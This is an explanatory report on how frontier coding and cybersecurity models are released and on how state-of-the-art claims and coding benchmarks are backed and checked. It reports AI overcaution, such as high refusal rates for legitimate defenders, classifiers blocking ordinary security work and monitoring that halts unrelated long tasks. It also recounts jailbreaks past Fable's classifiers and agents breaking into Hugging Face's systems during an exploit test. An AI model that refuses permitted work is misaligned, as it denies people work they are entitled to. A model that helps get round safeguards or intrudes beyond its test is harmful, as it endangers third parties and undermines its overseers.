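# How frontier coding and cybersecurity models are released, and how state-of-the-art claims are backed and checked

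## What a launch consists of and what "state of the art" can mean

A frontier model is an AI model close to the best that anyone can build at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies release new ones every few months, and programming and computer security are two of the uses they advertise most. In both, customers run the model as an agent, which reads files, executes commands, looks at the results and continues, sometimes for hours. The agent works inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions, memory and limits. A buyer can't judge this work from a few sample answers, so vendors publish test scores. Based on these scores, they usually call the model "state of the art", meaning that it beats all others, either on a named test or in a whole field.

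### The parts of a launch

A launch post is a vendor's public announcement of a model. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 launch post for the model of that name, has all the usual parts on one page. It opens with the claim that the model is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", then covers computer use, office work, coding, science and security in turn. It ends with the access terms, the price, a forty-row score table and seventeen numbered footnotes.

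OpenAI compiled the table but did not produce every number in it. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI ran Anthropic's Claude models itself. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the benchmark's developers produced the Claude scores for their official leaderboard. On BenchCAD, the Claude scores reflect three changes to the test that Anthropic described in its own document. A single row can therefore combine results from two or three teams that set the test up differently, and only the footnotes show this.

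Customer quotations come from companies that had early access to the model and tried it on their own work. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street reported "state-of-the-art performance on our internal coding benchmarks". One advantage of such tests is that the vendor is unlikely to have trained on a customer's private tasks. But Crepezzi gave no figures and compared the model only with OpenAI's previous one. The vendor also chooses which customers to quote. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it described its customer comments as "a selection".

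The system card is a longer document that the vendor publishes with the model, covering capability tests, safety tests and safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a typical example, covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex. It reports tests of whether the model refuses to write malware, whether it destroys a user's files, and how much it knows about biology and hacking. It also reports that OpenAI's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group judged the model to be below the company's "High" threshold for cyber capability. Vendors tend to put their less flattering results in the card. In this one, the new model was worse than its predecessor at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. The card sometimes comes out after the model. OpenAI released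 a security model called GPT-5.6-Cyber in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and promised its card for "a later date".

Vendors quote prices per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At launch, Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5. The access terms set out who may use the model, when, and with which restrictions. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying customers generally.

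### What vendors sell as a specialised model

GPT-5.2-Codex is the clearest case. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes it as a version of the general model GPT-5.2 "further optimized for agentic coding in Codex", the company's coding tool. OpenAI focused the extra work on long sessions, large restructurings of existing code, and performance on Windows. Buyers of such a model can expect higher coding scores than the general model gets, and perhaps lower scores elsewhere. OpenAI accepted a weaker jailbreak result, reasoning that nobody would use Codex as a general chatbot.

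According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026), the first GPT-5.5-Cyber was a preview trained mainly to refuse less and was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability". The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes a company demonstration in which the public GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit (working code that uses a vulnerability) for a published flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote the exploit, and GPT-5.5-Cyber went on to take over a test server.

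That description was out of date within seven weeks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, introduced a full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber that was also more capable. It scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the August successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is built on. But it did worse than Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to its sometimes producing shorter, less detailed reports. "Cyber" in a model's name is therefore a fairly reliable sign that it refuses less, but only some releases are also more capable.

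Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are what Anthropic's system card calls "two configurations" of one model. In Fable 5, classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) detect questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities, and redirect them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted and is available only to approved organisations. Anthropic kept the arrangement in November for *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). For ordinary programming, one score can reasonably stand for both configurations, since by Anthropic's early figures more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the switch to Opus. They need separate scores in security, because Fable made no progress on Anthropic's cyber tests when the classifiers were set to block requests outright. Rivals' comparisons can blur this distinction.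 The ExploitGym figures given for Fable in the Astra table are actually for Mythos, as OpenAI acknowledged in its last footnote.

Some models come from companies whose main product is a coding tool. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has its Composer models, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has the SWE series. These companies can train a model for the one harness in which their customers will use it. Cognition also writes a benchmark, FrontierCode, on which it scores its own model alongside other companies' models. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), its SWE-2 drops from third of eight models on the old version of the test to sixth on the new one, where it scores 23.9%. Cognition earns some trust by publishing this result about its own model, though it also has an interest in other companies' models. The Astra post quotes a Cognition executive praising Astra and announcing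 that Devin would use it from launch day.

### How a coding benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most coding benchmarks follow the pattern of SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues published in October 2023. Each of its 2,294 tasks is based on something that had already happened in one of twelve open-source Python projects.

Suppose a user reported that a date function crashes on 29 February, and a developer fixed it and added tests for the fix. The benchmark task starts from the project's repository, meaning all of its code, as it stood just before that fix. The model gets the repository and the bug report and has to return a patch, which is a list of lines to delete and add. A script applies the patch and runs hidden tests, which are automatic checks the model never saw. Some of these tests failed before the developer's fix and passed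 after it, so they show whether the bug is gone. Others passed both before and after the fix, and a failure in one of them shows that the patch broke something else. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

Grading depends only on how the code behaves, so the model's patch needn't resemble the developer's. This kind of grading takes little effort and is repeatable, but the score is only as reliable as the tests. A clumsy patch can pass, and a sound one can fail because a test requires a detail that wasn't in the bug report.

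Among later benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro keeps the same format, in which the model is given a repository and returns a patch, while Terminal-Bench has the agent work at a command line on a wider range of tasks. One task that Cognition reproduces is to rewrite part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, so that it gives identical answers and runs at least 5,000 times faster on hidden examples. FrontierCode is meant to grade what hidden tests miss. The projects' maintainers write criteria for each task, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the prompt mentions only one. The score is a weighted sum of these criteria, but a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero.

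Coding scores were already part of launches in early 2023, but the tests were small. In March of that year, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 67% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions. SWE-bench was far harder, and the best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved under 2% of it. Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 with a score of 13.86% on a sample of the tasks. That August, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by human programmers, and scores on it became the usual headline figure. Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49% in October. By December 2025, news coverage was citing SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which GPT-5.2-Codex scored 56.4% and 64%, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025). OpenAI had retired the Verified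 set by the time of the Astra table, which has no row for any version of SWE-bench.

### The main kinds of cybersecurity test

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or crack a cipher to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag. In an exploit task, it must write code that uses a vulnerability in real software to make the software do something it should not. In a cyber range, it attempts a whole multi-step attack on a simulated computer network.

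The tests become more realistic in roughly that order, but each attempt also costs more, so range results often rest on few runs. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, put GPT-5.5 through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 completed the chain in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Mythos did so in three. That difference is too small to rank the two models. OpenAI's own range also had no defenders who might notice the intruder, at least in 2025. The company treated top marks on all three kinds of test as necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating.

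### Five meanings of "state of the art"

The narrowest meaning of "state of the art" is the highest score on one test. OpenAI claimed this for GPT-5.2-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0. To support such a claim, a vendor needs scores for all the serious rivals, on the same version of the test and under comparable conditions, and a lead larger than the normal variation between runs. Near the top of its June post, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5-Cyber "sets new state-of-the-art performance on CyberGym", a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities. Further down, it described the same result, 85.6%, as "the highest CyberGym score we have measured from a single model". The evidence supports only the second wording, which allows for results that OpenAI never measured and for systems that combine several models.

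A broader claim is that a model is the best on most tests. Anthropic called Fable 5 "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks". Supporting that claim requires the complete list of tests, including the ones the model lost, and some reason to think that the vendor didn't choose the list after seeing the results. News coverage can also easily drop the word "nearly". Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the model beat its OpenAI and Google rivals "on all benchmarks, per Anthropic".

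Vendors often go one step further and drop the tests from the sentence altogether. "GPT‑6 Astra is the best model for software engineering to date," OpenAI wrote, above a table with these coding results:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best other model in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 73.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% (Claude Fable 5) |
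| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Internal Database Migration Tasks | 63.9% | 57.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 68.1 (Claude Opus 5) |

Astra leads on three rows and trails on three. Its widest lead, 6.1 points, is on an internal benchmark that outsiders can't rerun because OpenAI keeps the tasks private. Several of the other gaps are a few tenths of a point. These figures put Astra in a leading group with two or three Claude models. To justify calling it "the best", OpenAI would have had to argue that Terminal-Bench and database migration are better measures of software engineering than the other tests, and the post doesn't argue this.

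The third meaning is the best performance at a given cost, which has become a selling point. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, promises better results with fewer output tokens. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the cheaper model, Sol, came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. Token prices alone can't establish this, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Sol's prices are a quarter of Astra's, so to reach a fifth it must also have used fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them. The right evidence is each model's score and average cost per task at each effort level (the setting for how much it reasons). Cognition plots these and identifies the models that no other model beats on both cost and score. In October they included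 the expensive Opus 5.5 and three cheap small models, so several vendors could truthfully have made the claim at the same time.

A vendor can most easily support the claim that a model is the best it has released, because it can run all its own models in the same harness. OpenAI needed nothing from anyone else to claim that GPT-5.2-Codex had stronger cybersecurity capabilities "than any model we’ve released so far". A hurried reader may mistake such a claim for a comparison with the whole market.

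The remaining meaning is best among released models. Vendors sometimes claim more, as when Anthropic credited Mythos 5 with "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". No outsider can confirm that, since the leading companies hold models they haven't released. A vendor can defend a claim only about models on sale at a stated date, and only with scores from the version customers get. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, another exploit test, doesn't qualify because OpenAI ran the test with the production safeguards off. The version that went on sale refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit. The score is good evidence of how dangerous Astra could be without its safeguards, but not of what a customer could do with it on launch day.

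## Deciding who gets the model: open, staged and restricted release

A vendor decides who may use a model, when, and with which safeguards. Most coding models go on general sale on launch day. Some have a staged release, in which a few organisations get access before everyone else, or a restricted release, in which only organisations the vendor has vetted get access. A vendor can also publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

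Vendors that held back coding models in 2026 mainly cited security. A model that can trace a fault through a large program and repair it can often also write code that exploits it.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published its system card, but did not put the model on general sale. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside launch partners, among them Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens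 and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra later cost.

Anthropic justified the restriction by saying that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, many of them zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers), and that other companies would soon have models as good. Restricting access gave defenders time to find and patch flaws before attackers had the same tool. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first wanted to build better safeguards and test them on a less dangerous Opus model.

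How much a head start achieves depends on how long it lasts and how many defenders get it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the first 50 or so, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access, but it leaves out small firms, which attackers can also reach.

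Critics called the restriction a marketing tactic. A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell is also advertising the model's capability. When Anthropic announced the restriction, it also said Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a variety of coding tasks, at a time when hardly anyone could rerun the tests. OpenAI had criticised the restriction too, but on 30 April it limited its own security model to verified defenders. AppSec Santa (2026) quotes TechCrunch's headline: "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too."

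There was evidence of the danger beyond Anthropic's own claims, though the company may well have wanted the publicity. Google, which sells competing models, joined the project, and software maintainers patched flaws that the model had found. Outsiders would have found it much harder to confirm how the model compared with all others.

### A public Fable and a restricted Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. A week earlier it had written that general release needed safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. The most likely explanation is that Fable's safeguards are strong but imprecise. Anthropic had described the hard part as making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable's classifiers catch much legitimate security work along with the dangerous kind, and within days Anthropic acknowledged that many users found them too broad.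 Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small vetted group.

This split lets the vendor sell the model to programmers while limiting its riskiest abilities to people the vendor has checked. But every Fable customer uses the full model through a filter, so a jailbreak could unlock all the abilities the vendor meant to restrict. The split also gives the vendor influence over who prospers in the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes "a new power center in cybersecurity", in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools.

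In August Anthropic added a way to sell the model's results without access to the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the risk is greatest when users can steer a model directly and much lower when they receive only a patch or an alert. From 21 August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. It returns each flaw with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix, which a human must approve. Customers cannot ask for an exploit. This suits companies that want their own software repaired, but does little for firms hired to break into clients' systems.

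### The suspension of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the main first-hand source, says the company received an export control directive citing national security at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying, and left its other models running.

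According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak of Fable 5, which essentially meant asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. It found that other models on the market could discover them without a jailbreak.

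The risk intelligence firm RANE (2026) gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon reportedly sent the administration a report on a jailbreak that opened access to Mythos 5, and the White House worried that China could gain access to the model. The two accounts overlap more than they appear to, since anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers is using the model sold as Mythos, but they disagree about how much the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, and it said the government had offered it only verbal evidence.

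Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic wrote that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases across the industry would essentially stop. That is a fair point about consistency, but in making it Anthropic conceded that the filter between Fable and Mythos will sometimes fail. It expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

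Access returned in stages. An undated notice on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current model, says the export controls "have been lifted". It adds that Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 "for a set of US organizations" with the government's approval, so at least some American users regained access before the foreign partners did. By October, ordinary subscribers could use a successor, Fable 5.1.

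### Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic had started a Cyber Verification Program in April, with a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the rules as they stood in November:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
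|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

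Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weak points. People outside the programme can still use Claude to review code, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own software. Every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails) and physical damage, among other things.

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also run background checks, control the devices its staff use, and show evidence of expertise, which for a testing firm can be an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into Specialized Access and reviews every new application for that tier together with the US government. It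 also retains users' data by default to watch for misuse.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting an organisation. Anthropic is warier of applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

In April, only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. By November, a freelance researcher with a paid subscription and a passport could apply to use one, but only for defensive work, and might get an answer in two days.

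### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relaxes a public model's refusals for people who prove who they are. In the version OpenAI described in May, verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 to analyse malware, work out what a program does without its source code, and write an exploit for a published flaw to check that a patch worked. The model still refused to steal passwords, hide inside a system, deploy malware or attack other people's computers. A third level of access, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised attack work under closer supervision.

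In August OpenAI reorganised the programme, which it now also calls Daybreak Access, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents and testing patches. Daybreak Red offers the specially trained security models for penetration testing and advanced vulnerability research. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

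OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that Blue still has firm limits, although Axios described it as Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. With Blue instead of standard access, Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% on requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a flaw. It rose from 7.4% to 76.9% on red-team requests, which ask the model to play the attacker. But Astra with Blue completed only 3.5% of OpenAI's advanced security requests, an evaluation on which GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model released in August, had come close to a full score. So a buyer who knows only that a supplier has "Daybreak access" can't tell whether the supplier's model will do attack work.

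Individuals must verify their identity and switch on Advanced Account Security, OpenAI's stronger login protection. Those who don't switch it on get only standard access. Under the May rules, organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. OpenAI is also restricting access for high-risk entities and countries. It considers, among other factors, an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours security companies over firms that only want to protect themselves.

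Even top-tier customers may have to wait for the newest model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that it went first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* gives the price as $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, twice Astra's. OpenAI offsets the cost with credits, as Anthropic did, and its programme page lists $1 billion worth for defenders.

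### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an internal policy that rates how dangerous a model's abilities are and ties safeguards to the rating. For cybersecurity, a model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
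- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Astra was the first model to get this rating. In early August OpenAI announced that Astra might reach the threshold and delayed its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that it had. The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts watched Astra attack real software but could not give it ideas. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the job. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that the browser build lacked some of the official release's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Against a hardened operating system, Astra took no more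 than 12 hours to develop an exploit that raised its own privileges.

Outside test results were more mixed. Irregular, a security lab that evaluated Astra before release, found zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the lab's seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described two such successes from its expert tests, so the rating is a judgement, and probably a cautious one. A vendor that rates its own model Critical accepts delays and stricter safeguards, which is a reason to take the rating seriously, but the rating also advertises the model's capabilities.

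OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development as well as its release. Agents running the ExploitGym test had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused certain training runs, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring.

OpenAI gave Astra first to Daybreak member organisations, on 3 September. They still started with the full production safeguards, and OpenAI reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered rollout frustrated users and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised.

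The public version refuses nearly all requests for a proof of concept and blocks large-scale automated vulnerability research and the chaining of several exploits into one attack. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It also warned that its monitoring might pause or stop ordinary programmers' legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious link to security. When this happens in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API, which other software uses to call the model, the task ends.

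A staged release lets a vendor find faults in its safeguards while few people are using the model. But the few days between Astra's first customers and its general release gave defenders far too little time to patch much. Most of the protection came from the weeks of delay beforehand and Astra's refusals. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI released smaller GPT-6 models on 22 September, it rated them only High and reused the safeguards from the GPT-5.6 generation.

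### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

All these arrangements depend on the vendor controlling the computers that run the model, which lets it filter requests, watch for misuse, and cut customers off. Once the weights are public, users can run the model without the vendor's filters, and the vendor's only control is over what the model learned before release.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the gain, and the released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls such a frank account unusual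 for a launch, and Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both figures.

The removal probably did so little because Moonshot was trying to improve general coding and reasoning, the same skills to which Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Someone with the weights, enough computing power and a collection of exploits can also train the missing material back in.

Defenders can use open-weight models without being vetted and can keep their code on their own machines. After June, customers outside the United States had another reason to want these models, since no government order can switch off a downloaded copy. But that also means nobody can recall a dangerous model. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" and had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed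 ones. If that gap holds, restricting a closed model gives defenders a head start of months at best.

### Which scores an outsider can rerun

Anyone who pays for the tokens can rerun a coding benchmark on a publicly released model if the tasks are public. But a model that refuses nearly every request for a proof of concept will score close to zero on exploit tests, and that score reflects its safeguards much more than its ability.

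An outsider needs the vendor's permission to test the restricted version, and the vendor can revoke that permission. An independent researcher can get Mythos through Anthropic's Defense Access tier but can't properly rerun an exploit benchmark on it, because exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is only for organisations. Claude Security customers can judge whether the reported flaws are real, but they can't give the model a benchmark task.

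A published score may also come from a different version of the model than the one on sale. On Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2, the main results column is headed "Fable 5.2", but its 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attack tasks, is Mythos's score. In the same row, the score for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from a run without safeguards, and the one under "GPT-6 Astra" is for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic labels each of these differences, but none of the row's four scores comes from a model in the form the general public can buy. Anthropic also notes below the table that each lab's scores are based on different tasks. The problem is much smaller outside security. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

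Hosted models also change after launch. OpenAI notes in the Astra system card that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the scores it first published. An outsider whose score doesn't match the published one may therefore have tested a different version.

Published weights remove that difficulty, because a downloaded copy stays the same and testers can be certain which version they are testing. Outsiders could run coding benchmarks before the weights came out, through the company API that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on launch day, so Maier went too far in writing that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until then. Hardware is still an obstacle to running the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory at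 eight bits each. Outsiders can check only one of the two hacking scores, because Moonshot never released the version that scored 90.5%.

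## Choosing tests for a coding claim

A test used to support a claim to the best coding model should set tasks that a good programmer could solve from the description alone, and its grader should accept correct solutions and reject faulty ones. The test is contaminated if the answers appeared in the models' training data. It is saturated if the leading models all score near the maximum, because it then can't separate them, and many of the tasks they still fail may be defective. Outsiders should also be able to read the tasks, because the people who write a benchmark rarely find all its mistakes.

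Few benchmarks meet all these conditions for long. Publishing the tasks lets outsiders find errors, but the tasks can then end up in training data. Real bug reports make realistic tasks, but people wrote them for colleagues who could ask questions, which a model in a benchmark usually can't do.

Between February and July 2026, OpenAI gave up on two coding benchmarks it had promoted, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Vendors had used both for headline scores, and experts had reviewed both before release.

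### SWE-bench Verified

To build the Verified set, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, OpenAI examined whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

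OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

One defective task comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had asked for its diagram-drawing program to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developer who added the feature wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, although the user never mentioned it. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the test file won't load. OpenAI calls such tests "narrow" and found them in 35.5% of the audited tasks.

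Another 18.8% had "wide" tests, which check for things the description leaves out. For example, a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, finds roots in modular arithmetic but missed the root zero in some cases. The developer fixed this bug and two others in a single change. The benchmark's description covers only the missing root, but the tests cover all three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

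The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model had trouble with and so were more likely to be defective. The 82 defective tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. An error rate of about one in six does little harm when the best models solve half the tasks, but much more when they solve four-fifths. If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The research group Epoch AI had earlier judged the benchmark's error rate "relatively low", but its current page, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels the benchmark "Flawed".

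GPT-5.2 solved 31 defective tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the industry's gain over the previous six months. One of these tasks, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows it recalled that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1. A human Django expert might have known this too, and such knowledge is useful in real work. But a model that programs equally well and hasn't read Django's release notes would fail the task.

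OpenAI then checked three models for contamination: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It used GPT-5 to question them. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, the description, the developer's fix and the hidden tests. It had 15 turns to draw details out of the model and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, from "none" to "strong". In the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given too much away. OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

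All three models remembered parts of the benchmark. Gemini, given only a task ID, produced the new pattern that a Django fix used to validate usernames, along with the line numbers. Claude quoted word for word a comment and the four lines of code below it, all of which a fix removed from the astronomy library Astropy. GPT-5.2, given part of a task's description, named the right file and method and wrote the exact condition that the developer had added. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, although GPT-5.2 put the new lines too early in the function.

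This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't show how many points they gained. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, and it said that models do better on tasks they have seen but gave no figures. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites an older study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that gives some idea of how large the gain could be. On two earlier benchmarks of short programs, they found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between performance on the tasks most similar to the training data and on those least similar. Some of that gap may exist because tasks that resemble common code are also easier.

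OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better tests existed. The same questioning of models had also found contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, designed SWE-Bench Pro to avoid the faults of earlier benchmarks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, it has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects: 731 that are public, 858 that Scale holds back, and 276 from the private code of 18 startups. The public projects use licences such as the GPL, which puts conditions on reusing the code, and Scale hoped this would discourage AI companies from training on it. Scale's experts also checked the tests and wrote requirements for each task that give the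 model the details the tests depend on. In Scale's first results, the best model, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the public tasks.
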